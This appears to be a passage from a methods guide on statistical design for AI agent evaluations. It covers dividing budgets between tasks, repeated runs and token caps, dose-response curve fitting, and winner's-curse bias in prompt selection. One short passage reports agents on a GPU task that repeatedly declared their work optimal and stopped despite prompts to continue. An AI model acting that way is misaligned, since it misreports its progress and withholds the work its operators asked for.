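If a new task costs nothing beyond its runs, one run per task is best whatever the two variances are. But someone usually has to write the task, check its scorer and perhaps pay people to complete it for timing. Let c_t be the cost of adding a task and c_r the cost of a run. A budget B then pays for B/(c_t + r·c_r) tasks, and the variance becomes

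Var = (σ_b² + σ_w²/r)(c_t + r·c_r) / B

After multiplying out the brackets, only two terms depend on r. One is σ_b²·c_r·r, which grows with r, and the other is σ_w²·c_t/r, which shrinks. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the best number of runs per task:

r* = √[(c_t/c_r) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)]

The budget has dropped out, so a richer evaluator should buy more tasks and leave the number of repeats alone. If a task costs ten times as much as a run, the example gives r* = √(10 × 0.10/0.15), or 2.6. With a budget worth 1,000 runs, the options are:

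| Runs per task | Tasks affordable | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 83 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 76 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 66 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.7 |

The minimum is shallow, so a rough guess at the variances is usually good enough. Going from r to r + 1 runs per task is worthwhile if c_t/c_r exceeds r(r + 1)σ_b²/σ_w². With these variances, a second run per task is worthwhile only if a new task costs more than 3 times as much as a run, a third only if it costs more than 9 times as much, and a fourth only if it costs more than 18 times as much.

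An evaluator who will use the same suite on ten systems can assign a tenth of c_t to each. In the example, a task then costs the same as a run, and the best r falls back to 1. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. Tasks in the same family are correlated, so a new task from an existing family adds less information than one from a new family.

### How much agent runs vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run noise on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They combined three AIs, two scaffolds and two settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly an AI picks its next token. Each of the 12 resulting systems went through all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. A system's best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation across its passes was 0.7 to 1.8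 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the output repeatable, didn't remove the noise. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two systems with 80% power takes nine passes per system, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

A standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs of the 500 tasks implies a run variance of σ_w² = 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. One combination with that standard deviation had an average success rate of 34.4%, so its total variance was 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23, about half of which came from runs. As an estimate of the success rate on similar repair tasks in general, a single pass therefore has a standard error of 2.1 points, and averaging ten passes reduces it only to 1.6. The sample sizes that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend don't account for task variance, so they suit only claims about those 500 tasks.

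Repeats matter more when comparing two systems on the same tasks, because task-related errors partly cancel. In this case, σ_b² becomes the variance of the difference in the systems' success probabilities. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied more than 100,000 pairs of AIs and found that run noise is usually larger than task noise in these paired comparisons. On the HumanEval programming problems, a difference between two typical AIs must reach about 11 points to be significant if the analyst ignores the pairing and uses single runs. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

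One of Wang's examples compares two versions of an AI trained from the same checkpoint. The task standard error was about a sixth of the run standard error, so the variance ratio is about 36. If each task costs as much as ten runs, r* is 19 instead of 2.6. Showing whether a new checkpoint has improved can therefore take far more repeats than measuring its overall level on the same suite.

### Choosing the split from a pilot

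The evaluator rarely knows the variances in advance but can estimate them from a small pilot. Two runs on task j disagree with probability 2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), so half the disagreement rate estimates σ_w², and subtracting that from p̄(1 − p̄) gives an estimate of σ_b². For example, if 30 tasks are run twice each, the average success rate is 50%, and the two runs disagree on six tasks, the estimates are σ_w² = 0.10 and σ_b² = 0.15, the same values as in the earlier example.

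Six disagreements in 30 is weak evidence, because the exact 95% interval for the rate runs from 8% to 39%. If each task costs as much as ten runs, the optimal number of runs per task, r*, could be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.8. Three runs per task would still give a variance within 11% of the lowest possible at either end of that range, because the variance changes slowly near its minimum.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested pilot-based planning on 200 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The results of a 30-question pilot determined whether each further call went to a new question, a new wording of the prompt or a repeat. Differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance and prompt wording 2.7%, so the plan added new questions first. Making every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4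 times as much error at the same budget. When each question was asked once with a single prompt, the error stopped falling once all the questions had been used. The pilot-based plan then added new prompt wordings, and at the largest budgets it had about half the error of the single-prompt plan.

That halving is possible only if the goal is to estimate accuracy on those 200 questions. For an estimate of accuracy on MMLU-style questions in general, most of the error would still come from the choice of questions, and averaging over more prompts would lower the standard error by only about 5%.

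In *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) tested three ways to split a budget of about 34 million tokens. Their systems searched the web for evidence and then answered a question from it, so the evaluators could repeat the whole search or only the final answer. The score was the difference in F1 points between two search strategies, where F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

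| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

Adding questions worked better than repeating runs, as the formula predicts when the questions already exist and cost nothing to add. This is consistent with Wang, who found gains from averaging on benchmarks with a fixed number of questions.

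A pilot of 96 questions predicted all three standard errors to within 4%, but assuming that the standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions was just as accurate. The ranking was also less clear when cost was measured in dollars rather than tokens. The widest split needed 5,435 search requests and the narrowest 2,128, and Ning and colleagues could not establish which was more precise per dollar.

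Their results also give reason for caution about short pilots. On the same 48 questions, the estimated share of variance due to questions fell from 70% with two searches per question to 32% with five. Using the second estimate in the formula for r* would more than double the recommended number of repeats.

### Error that more tasks can't remove

All these calculations treat the system, including its scaffold, as fixed. A claim about what the underlying AI can do across scaffolds needs another term, σ_s²/s, where s is the number of scaffolds tested and σ_s² is the variance they cause. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which 17 AIs attempted 89 command-line tasks with up to six scaffolds. Differences in how well particular AIs and scaffolds worked together shifted scores with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

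Adding that to the earlier example raises the standard error for 100 single runs from 5 points to 6.1. With 1,000 tasks it is 3.8, and no number of tasks can bring it below 3.5. Splitting the 1,000 tasks evenly over four scaffolds reduces the standard error from 3.8 to 2.4 without adding runs.

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard publishes intervals that reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Four of the 16 pairs of adjacent AIs on the leaderboard are clearly different by those intervals. When Messing also included the variation from tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

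*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, a study from October 2026, applied the same reasoning to nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 runs by 54 AIs using 13 scaffolds. It measures the reliability of a ranking as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. For underlying AIs, this is

reliability = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_AT²/m + σ_AS²/s + σ_e²/(ms))

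Here σ_A² is the variance between AIs, σ_AT² is the variance from particular tasks suiting particular AIs, σ_AS² is the variance from particular scaffolds suiting particular AIs, and σ_e² is the remaining variance. As m grows, the terms divided by m approach zero, but σ_AS²/s does not change.

The rankings of complete systems were very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994 depending on the benchmark. Reliability for the underlying AIs ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and infinitely many extra tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web browsing tasks, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

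The size of the scaffold effect is uncertain because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the other three had three. With so few scaffolds, as with only three or four task families, the estimate depends heavily on the priors. For Online-Mind2Web, the study's estimate of how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

An AI can suit one benchmark and not another, just as it can suit one scaffold and not another. The study projects that spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of runs cost over $47,000. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, with a projected reliability of 0.71.

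A threshold claim requires reliable scores, not just a reliable ranking. A scaffold that adds 10 points to every AI's score leaves the ranking unchanged but moves every threshold, and the study found that scores were much less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. If the concern is misuse, the average over scaffolds is also the wrong quantity to estimate. An attacker would use the best scaffold available, so the budget should go towards finding a strong one and measuring the AI with it.

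Automated scoring brings in the same kind of error. On 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate, Messing found that differences between three AI judges caused 44% of the variance, and prompt wording less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut the standard error by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

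With a single judge, more data can make an interval less trustworthy, because the interval narrows around that judge's opinion. Messing computed 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two AI answers. The intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

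### When the suite itself is the target

Sometimes the tasks in the suite are the only ones that matter, for example if they are the actual computer systems a company wants to protect. If the suite has M tasks and the evaluator draws m of them at random, the variance is approximately

Var = (1 − m/M)·σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mr)

If the claim is only about the tasks in the suite, the first term is zero once the evaluator has run them all, and only repeated runs can reduce the standard error further. Running the 20 tasks five times each then gives a standard error of 3 points instead of 9. If the suite contains every available task but the claim is about a wider population, the between-task variance remains, and repeats soon add too little precision to justify the extra runs.

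Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, have an even narrower target. They plan five runs on each of 880 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and want to estimate the average of those 4,400 outcomes without doing all the runs. If the five runs on each task always agree, one run per task gives the exact average, but the evaluator can't know from one run that the others would have agreed. A valid interval based on single runs therefore has to be wide.

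Their September 2026 method uses part of the budget to check whether repeated runs of a task agree. With 1,100 runs, it tries every task once and repeats 220 chosen at random. The width of the interval depends on how many of those 220 pairs disagree. If none do, the rule of three from earlier gives an upper bound of about 1.4% on the disagreement rate, so the missing runs can add little error. The median interval was 30.6% narrower than with 1,100 outcomes drawn at random from the grid, and the interval was narrower for 15 of 16 AI configurations. For an interval 4 points wide, the method needed a median of 1,100 runs, compared with 1,760 for random sampling.

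The gain is unlikely to carry over to a small suite of expensive tasks. In simulations where all runs on a task agreed and about a tenth of the tasks had a repeat, a related interval was 31% wider than the one from random sampling with 128 tasks, but 34% narrower with 512. On recorded agent runs of up to two attempts each, the main method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 comparisons.

The narrow intervals also don't account for uncertainty about new tasks. With a between-task variance of 0.15, a 95% interval for the wider population of tasks would be at least 5 points wide after 880 tasks, however many times the evaluator repeated each one. Because Cheng and colleagues leave out this uncertainty, which new tasks would reduce, they can favour some repeats even though the cost formula favours none.

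### When each task's own result matters

Running a hundred tasks once each gives almost no information about any single task. An evaluator who wants to know which tasks the system does reliably, or to estimate pass@k, must run each task several times, because neither can be determined from the average success rate.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines a case where a decision depends on the success rate for each task. Developers label a training problem as too hard if an AI solves it in less than about 10% of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, labels were more reproducible when they came from one estimate using all the attempts than when four separate estimates, each using 32 attempts, had to agree. For a problem with a true success rate of 5%, the single estimate would apply the label 99% of the time, compared with 74% for the four-part rule. Evaluators should therefore combine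 repeated runs on a task into one estimate before applying any cut-off.

Sometimes the analyst wants to estimate the spread of outcomes itself, for instance when a hierarchical model needs σ_b². The variance of the observed rates overstates σ_b² by σ_w²/r, so with two runs per task, the running example gives 0.20 instead of 0.15. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out that more tasks improve the estimate of the between-task variance, and more runs per task improve the estimate of the run variance.

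Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, encountered this problem when they measured how much an AI judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt. As a check, they gave a judge identical prompts under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per prompt, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. In a comparison of two judges, the correction changed which one appeared more sensitive to wording. Feng and colleagues also show that doubling the calls per prompt halves the smallest effect the test can detect, while doubling the number of items reduces it by only 29%. For this test, the budget is therefore better spent on repeats than on more items, which is the opposite of the result for a mean score.

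The choice of target also seems to explain why studies of human ratings disagree about whether to collect more items or more ratings per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest total number of ratings that could reliably compare two AI systems. On every dataset, 1,000 or fewer were enough for at least one metric, and the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 per item could be worthwhile. Yet *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each of n documents ranked systems more consistently than two ratings on each of n/2.

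People disagree about many items, and some metrics compare the full distribution of their answers with the system's. According to Pandita and colleagues, these metrics do better with many ratings per item. Ranking systems by average score doesn't require each item's distribution, so in that case it is better to spread the ratings over more items.

Raters, like scaffolds, can add an error that persists across items, because a strict rater grades every item strictly. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) included such habits in its analysis, p-values rose and significant results required larger budgets. The budget for an evaluation graded by people should therefore account for the number of graders as well as the number of tasks and runs.

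## Dividing a budget between effort levels and repeated runs

After choosing the tasks, the evaluator has to decide how much effort each run gets. Forty runs on one task could all have the same token cap, or they could be split across four caps, with ten runs at each. The better choice depends on how much the evaluator already knows about the success curve, and on whether a run at one effort level also shows what would have happened at a lower one.

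### How much information a run adds

As in the earlier logistic fit, a run that succeeds with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the information about the curve's height at that dose. This is 0.25 at 50% success, 0.16 at 20% or 80%, 0.05 at 5% or 95%, and 0.01 at 1% or 99%. A success that was nearly certain beforehand rules out very little, so about 25 runs at 99% success provide as much information as one run at 50%.

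If the evaluator knows the slope b, the best way to estimate the 50% threshold is to put every run at the threshold. Braess and Dette (2007) include this case among their examples in *On the number of support points of maximin and Bayesian optimal designs*. With n runs, the standard error is 2/(b√n) doublings. For 40 runs and the slope of 0.908 from the earlier four-cap example, that is 0.35 doublings, compared with 0.39 for the four caps.

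Runs at a higher cap also use more tokens. If each run uses its whole cap, the information per token is highest where 1 − 2p = 0.69/b. In the four-cap example, this is at 12% success, with a cap of about 0.6 million tokens, and each token there provides 1.9 times as much information as at the threshold. This gain depends on knowing the slope, b. If the slope is below 0.69, information per token keeps rising as the cap shrinks, but very small caps would be a poor choice because a small error in the slope would then cause a very large error in the estimated threshold.

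### Why one level is not enough

Suppose 47 of 50 runs succeed at a cap of 8 million tokens, a success rate of 94%. The logit of 94% is 2.75. If the logit rises by 1.5 with each doubling of the cap, the 50% threshold is 1.8 doublings below the tested cap, at 2.2 million tokens. If it rises by 0.5, the threshold is 5.5 doublings below, at about 180,000 tokens. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 13, and the 50 runs fit both equally well. More runs at 8 million tokens would give a better estimate of the success rate at that cap but would not help determine the slope, so the threshold would remain just as uncertain.

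Even a lucky choice of cap leaves the 80% threshold uncertain. If half the runs succeed, the cap is close to the 50% threshold whatever the slope is, but the 80% threshold could be 0.9 doublings higher (with a slope of 1.5) or 2.8 (with a slope of 0.5). *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) describes the same weakness in methods that home in on a threshold one run at a time. The slope can't be estimated very accurately when all the doses (here, caps) are close together.

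### Two doses for a roughly known curve

To estimate both the height and the slope, an evaluator can put half the runs at each of two doses, one on either side of the threshold, where the logits of the success rate are −c and +c. Moving the doses apart widens the range over which the slope is measured, but makes each run less informative. The information about the height is proportional to p(1 − p), and the information about the slope to c²p(1 − p), where p is the success rate at either dose. The most widely used criterion, D-optimality, maximises the product of the two, which makes the joint region of uncertainty for height and slope as small as possible. The product is largest when c × tanh(c/2) = 1, which gives a c of 1.54 and success rates of 18% and 82%.

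Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, explain the efficiency of a design in terms of runs: a design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many runs for the same precision. By that measure, the choice of doses has a wide margin for error:

| Success rates at the two doses | Runs needed to match 100 runs at the best doses |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 230 |
| 30% and 70% | 126 |
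| 18% and 82% | 100 |
| 10% and 90% | 113 |
| 5% and 95% | 160 |
| 1% and 99% | 492 |

In the four-cap example, the best two caps would be about 0.87 million and 9.2 million tokens. With 20 runs at each and the same underlying curve, Fieller's interval for the 50% threshold would be 1.4 to 5.9 million tokens, only slightly narrower than the original 1.3 to 6.2 million. The interval for the 80% threshold would narrow much more, because the wider spacing gives a better estimate of the slope. It was 4.4 to about 200 million tokens and would become 4.2 to about 35 million. The two-cap plan could use a third more tokens in total, however. Cutting it to 30 runs in total would make the token totals equal, and the upper end of the 80% interval would then be about 60 million.

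The best doses depend on which threshold the evaluator wants to estimate. For the 95% threshold of a known curve, Khuri and colleagues calculate that 91% of runs should go to the dose where success is about 92%, and the other 9% to the dose where it is about 8%. In the four-cap example, that means about 36 runs at 18 million tokens and 4 at 450,000. The standard error would be 0.77 doublings, compared with 0.99 for an even split between the 18% and 82% doses. The choice of curve also matters a great deal at 95%, and neither standard error accounts for it.

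When the higher dose exceeds the budget, one dose should be the largest the budget allows and the other should be further from the threshold than that one, as *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) proves for logistic and probit curves. If the largest allowed cap gives 50% success, for example, the other cap should give about 8%. The percentages also depend on the assumed curve, and for a probit curve the best unrestricted pair is about 13% and 87%. *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies* (2022) reports that a two-parameter curve for pass-or-fail data never needs more than three doses under this criterion, provided the evaluator knows the curve.

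### Placing doses on an unknown curve

This advice is circular because, to find the caps that give 18% and 82% success, the evaluator needs to know the threshold and slope that the runs are supposed to estimate. Khuri and colleagues call this the design dependence problem and consider it largely unresolved.

Suppose an evaluator expects a threshold of 2.8 million tokens and chooses caps of 0.87 and 9.2 million, but the system is better than expected and its threshold is 0.35 million. The success rates at the two caps are then 77% and 99%. Efficiency falls to 34%, so the evaluator needs about three times as many runs. In three evaluations out of four, all 20 runs at the higher cap succeed, and maximum likelihood gives no finite slope.

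Steep curves make this worse. With a slope of 2 per doubling, the caps that give 18% and 82% success differ by a factor of only 2.9. If an evaluator tests caps of 1, 10 and 100 million tokens, all the informative caps could easily fall between two of those.

Bayesian design replaces the single guess with a prior and chooses the doses that do best on average over it. Khuri and colleagues calculated such designs for several priors. Rescaled to a slope centred on 0.908 per doubling, the number of doses they recommend is:

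| Threshold known to within | Slope between 0.88 and 0.94 | Slope between 0.3 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.3 either way | 2 | 2 |
| A factor of 3 either way | 2 | 3 |
| A factor of 100 either way | 6 | 8 |

The three-dose design puts 39% of runs at each outer dose and 22% in the middle. The eight-dose design gives every dose nearly the same share and spaces the doses roughly two doublings apart across almost the whole prior range. With forty runs, that would be five at each of eight caps. Khuri and colleagues also found that the designs depended much more on the prior for the threshold than on the prior for the slope, so results from an earlier system or a few cheap trial runs are most useful for narrowing down the threshold.

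Braess and Dette proved that the number of doses can grow without limit as the prior widens, although the growth may be too slow to notice. In one of their examples, based on an exponential curve, a parameter that could lie anywhere from 1 to 3,000 required only four doses, one of which had 95% of the weight.

It is less clear how much an evaluator loses by keeping the simpler design. Idais (2026), in *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty*, studied logistic curves on a bounded range of doses. Under narrow priors, two doses remained best. Under wide priors, the best design used three doses, with about 46% of runs at the bottom of the range, 27% near the middle and 27% at the top. Keeping the original two doses still gave 93% to 94% efficiency, so 6% to 8% more runs would have made up the difference. But at the centre of the wide priors, the success rate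 was already 95% at the lowest dose and above 99% at the highest, so the threshold lay outside the tested range, whereas an evaluator would want it inside. In the earlier example, the loss was far greater when a narrow pair of doses missed the threshold.

A third dose also helps to check the assumed curve. Atkinson and Woods note that a design with only as many doses as parameters can't do this. A logistic curve passes exactly through any two different success rates, so 18% at one cap and 82% at another could mean that success is heading for 100% or that it has levelled off at 82%. Ten runs at a cap where the logistic curve predicts 98% success would help to distinguish these cases. The probability of two or more failures would be 2% if the logistic curve is right and 56% if the ceiling is 82%. In the four-cap example, that cap would be about 55 million tokens, so these ten runs could cost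 more than the other 40 together.

### Reading lower caps from long runs

If effort is measured in tokens rather than in some other way, the evaluator needs to run tests only at the highest cap and can read the results for lower caps from the logs, as McFadyen and colleagues did. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares AI systems on offensive and defensive security tasks, used this method to find what each system would have scored with a limit of $0.80 per run.

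This works only if the system's behaviour doesn't depend on the cap the evaluator announces, and in many evaluations it could. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), every system is told how much of its allowance it has used and how much is left, and it can stop early. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents with 5 million tokens and 10 hours can check what remains at any time. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to adjust to a stated budget. An agent told it has 1 million tokens may try the quickest approach first, while the same agent with 50 million may spend its first million reading documentation. Cutting off the 50-million-token run at 1 million would then understate what the agent can do with a budget of 1 million.

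The scorer also needs to record successes when they happen. If a system finds the answer after 2 million tokens but spends another 3 million checking it before submitting, the log records the success at 5 million. With a smaller token cap, the system might have submitted earlier.

To check the condition, an evaluator can announce a low cap for some runs and compare their success rate with that of the long runs cut off at the same point. With 20 runs of each type and success near 50%, the standard error of the difference is 16 percentage points, so a check that small can detect only a large effect. *Beyond Success Rate* ran one system, DeepSeek v4 Flash, under separate caps of $2.10 and $4.20. The system scored 0.9 points better under the higher cap, with an interval from −4.9 to +6.9. This shows that doubling the budget made little or no difference to its score. Showing whether the announced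 cap mattered would require comparing the $2.10 runs with the $4.20 runs cut off at $2.10.

Results at different caps are correlated when they are read from the same runs, so *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) calculates intervals by resampling whole runs, keeping each run's entire curve together. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for long coding and optimisation sessions. When it compares a system's best score at two budgets, it also leaves out pairs from the same session, because the best score so far can never fall and the larger budget therefore can't have the lower score.

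When a run ends before the cap, *Predict Before You Modify* carries its last score forward to the full budget. This is reasonable if the system would have stopped there anyway. But if the run crashed or the scaffold stopped it, carrying the score forward treats an unknown result as a failure to improve.

### A few long runs or many short ones

With logged runs, the evaluator no longer has to divide the budget among caps but still has to choose how long the runs should be. Suppose a system always succeeds at some task eventually, and the tokens it needs have a median of 4 million and a standard deviation of one doubling. An evaluator with 32 million tokens could choose any of these plans:

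| Plan | Expected successes | Chance of no success | Standard error of the median, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 runs capped at 1 million | 0.7 | 48% | 0.48 |
| 8 runs capped at 4 million | 4 | 0.4% | 0.39 |
| 2 runs capped at 16 million | 2 | 0.05% | 0.71 |

The last column assumes that the evaluator logs when each success happens and already knows the spread of one doubling. Almost half the time, the 32 short runs would produce no successes and give only a lower limit for the median, even though their figure in this column is fairly good. When one or two do succeed, the evaluator has to rely on the assumed curve to extrapolate from its bottom 2% to the middle, whereas the eight medium runs reach the middle directly.

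Logging the token count of each success matters most for long runs. A run capped at 16 million tokens would succeed 98% of the time, so recording only pass or fail would provide about an eighth as much information about the median as also logging the token count. At a cap of 4 million, it would provide 78% as much.

The table also understates the value of long runs, because it assumes each one uses its full cap. Runs under the 16-million cap would use only about 5 million tokens on average, since most would succeed well before reaching it. If the evaluator uses the leftover tokens for more runs, 32 million tokens allow about six runs at this cap, with six successes and a standard error of 0.39 doublings. The 4-million cap allows about ten runs, with five successes and a standard error of 0.35. The two plans are then nearly equal in precision, but only the longer runs give much information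 about the upper part of the curve.

Hopeless runs strengthen the case for shorter caps, because each one uses its whole allowance. If 40% of runs never succeed, as in the earlier restart example, 32 million tokens cover about nine runs at the 4-million cap, with 2.7 expected successes, or between three and four runs at the 16-million cap, with 2.0. But with short runs, you can't tell hopeless runs from slow ones. A reasonable compromise is to give most runs a cap near the expected median and one or two a much higher cap. For example, 32 million tokens also cover one run at 16 million and four at 4 million. This split has three expected successes and raises the standard error from 0.39 to 0.48 doublings, but the longer run can show what happens after 4 million tokens.

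A very long cap can also be wasted if agents stop working before they reach it. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run on a GPU programming problem in which agents repeatedly declared their work optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue. Such a run doesn't show what another 10 million tokens of real work would achieve.

An evaluator who wants the best solution rather than a threshold estimate should divide the budget differently. Liu, Mang and colleagues gave Kimi K2.7 a total of 100 million tokens on a shape-packing problem with a continuous score. Of the six splits they tried, three equal sessions did best, beating one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. Elo ratings are based on pairwise comparisons, and these gaps correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of them.

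Their rule for choosing the number of sessions is less convincing. It divides the total budget by the session length at which starting afresh becomes as productive as continuing, then rounds down. That length was 38 million tokens, so the rule as written gives two sessions, although they report a prediction of three. They also needed the system's full curve on the same problem to find that length. The rule could help with later runs on that problem, but an evaluator with a new task and few runs would not have the curve.

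### Prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning

A run with one prompt doesn't show what would have happened with another, so each prompt, scaffold or fine-tuned version of a system needs its own runs. Each also has to be prepared first. If the budget covers 100 runs and preparing a version uses as much of it as 15 runs, two versions leave 35 runs for each, four leave 10, and six leave fewer than two. As with expensive tasks, there is reason to test fewer versions, with more runs of each, when setup uses much of the budget.

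Fine-tuning can be cheaper to study at several effort levels, because one training run can produce checkpoints after, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The evaluator still has to test each checkpoint separately. As with announced caps, stopping a long run early may not give the same result as planning a short one, because developers often adjust the training schedule to the planned length.

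Prompts and scaffolds usually have no natural order, so the evaluator can't fit a curve through them and usually just wants to know how well the best one does. As in the earlier example of eight prompts, the highest observed score is partly luck. If K versions are equally good and each has n runs, the winner's score is too high by about

e_K × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where e_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution: 0.56 for two versions, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.87 for twenty. The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, and quadrupling the runs only halves it. In the eight-prompt example, 40 runs per prompt instead of ten would still leave an excess of 11 percentage points.

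When the prompts really differ in success rate, the evaluator often picks the wrong one and also overstates its performance. Suppose the true success rates of possible prompts centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the evaluator tries eight prompts with ten runs each. On average, the highest-scoring prompt scores about 76% but has a true success rate of only about 58%, while the best of the eight has a true rate of about 64%.

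To correct the overstatement, the evaluator could use five runs per prompt to choose a winner, then use the remaining 40 runs on that winner and report only those. The winner's true rate would average about 56% instead of 58%, but the reported estimate would be unbiased for the chosen prompt, with a standard error of 8 points. Losing two points of performance to remove an 18-point error seems well worth it.

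Fresh runs don't make up for choosing a weaker prompt. A well-resourced attacker might find the 64% prompt, or a better one outside the eight, so the fresh estimate is probably too low for a question about misuse. The evaluator can use more selection runs to look for a better prompt, but should still report the score from fresh runs. Partial pooling can also correct the winner's score without fresh runs if the evaluator has a good estimate of how much the prompts differ, but an estimate from eight noisy scores will be rough.

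The same bias can make an effort curve rise when extra effort has no effect. Suppose an evaluator tries one prompt at the low-effort level and eight at the high-effort level, with ten runs each, and plots the best score at each level. If every prompt succeeds half the time at both levels, the curve will rise from about 50% to about 72% on average. New runs of the best prompt from each level would average about 50% at both.

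### Which allocation suits which goal

In this table, "derived" means the allocation follows from the calculations above and depends on their assumptions about the curve. "Tested" means someone compared the allocation with alternatives on real AI runs.

| Goal | Allocation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold, with a known slope | All runs near the expected threshold | Derived |
| Threshold and slope, with the threshold known to within a factor of 3 | Two doses near 18% and 82% success, plus one between them if the slope is uncertain | Derived |
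| Threshold and slope, with the threshold known only to within a factor of 100 | Six to eight doses, about two doublings apart if there are eight | Derived |
| 95% threshold of a roughly known curve | Nine-tenths of runs near 92% success, the rest near 8% | Derived |
| Whether the curve levels off below 100% | Some runs well above the 82% dose | Derived |
| Tokens needed for one task | Logged runs capped near the expected median, plus one or two much longer | Derived |
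| Success rate of the best of several prompts | About half the runs to choose a prompt, the rest as fresh runs of the winner | Derived |
| Best solution from a fixed number of tokens | A few sessions of medium length | Tested by Liu, Mang and colleagues on a packing problem and on the research benchmark MLS-Bench |

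## Choosing the next run and deciding when to stop

The best settings to test depend on the threshold, so it makes sense to divide the budget into stages. With 40 runs, an evaluator might use eight on a pilot, one at each of eight caps from 0.5 million to 64 million tokens. Fitting a curve to those results shows roughly where success begins. The evaluator then uses the next 16 runs at the caps that would best determine the curve under that fit. After a second fit, the last 16 go to the caps expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. All 40 runs count towards the final estimate if the system and protocol stay the same.

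Choosing doses this way matters most when the dose is task difficulty or a cap that the evaluator announces to the system. When a cap is not announced, evaluators can use the logs of long runs to get results for lower caps.

### Rules for choosing the next dose

The up-and-down method began in explosives testing (Minard 2020, *4525 Estimates of Dose Response using the Dixon Up-and-Down Method*), and W. J. Dixon and A. M. Mood published it in 1948. The evaluator chooses a series of increasing doses, such as caps that double at each step. The next run goes one step up after a failure and one step down after a success. Successes are more common above the 50% threshold and failures are more common below it, so the runs gather around the threshold.

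This rule assumes only that success becomes more likely as the dose rises, but the usual analysis also assumes a normal or logistic curve. Each dose depends on the previous result, so the observations are not independent, which is why *Dose optimization of remimazolam as an adjunct to propofol for gastroscopy sedation* avoids ordinary group comparisons. No one can calculate in advance exactly how many runs a given precision will take. Anaesthetists often plan for 20 to 40 patients, and *Intrathecal dexmedetomidine as an adjuvant to plain ropivacaine for spinal anesthesia* used 30 per group.

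Runs clustered around 50% success provide little information about the 80% or 95% threshold, which helps explain the very wide Fieller interval in the up-and-down propofol trial. A variant called the biased coin raises the dose after every failure but lowers it after only a small, randomly chosen fraction of successes. If that fraction is 5%, upward and downward moves balance where the success probability p satisfies 1 − p = 0.05p, so p is about 95.2%.

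The continual reassessment method comes from cancer trials, where researchers look for the dose at which a chosen target share of patients, often 20% to 35%, suffer severe side effects. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*. Researchers first guess the share at each dose and link the guesses with a curve that often has only one free parameter. After each result, they update the curve and give the next patient the dose whose estimated share is closest to the target.

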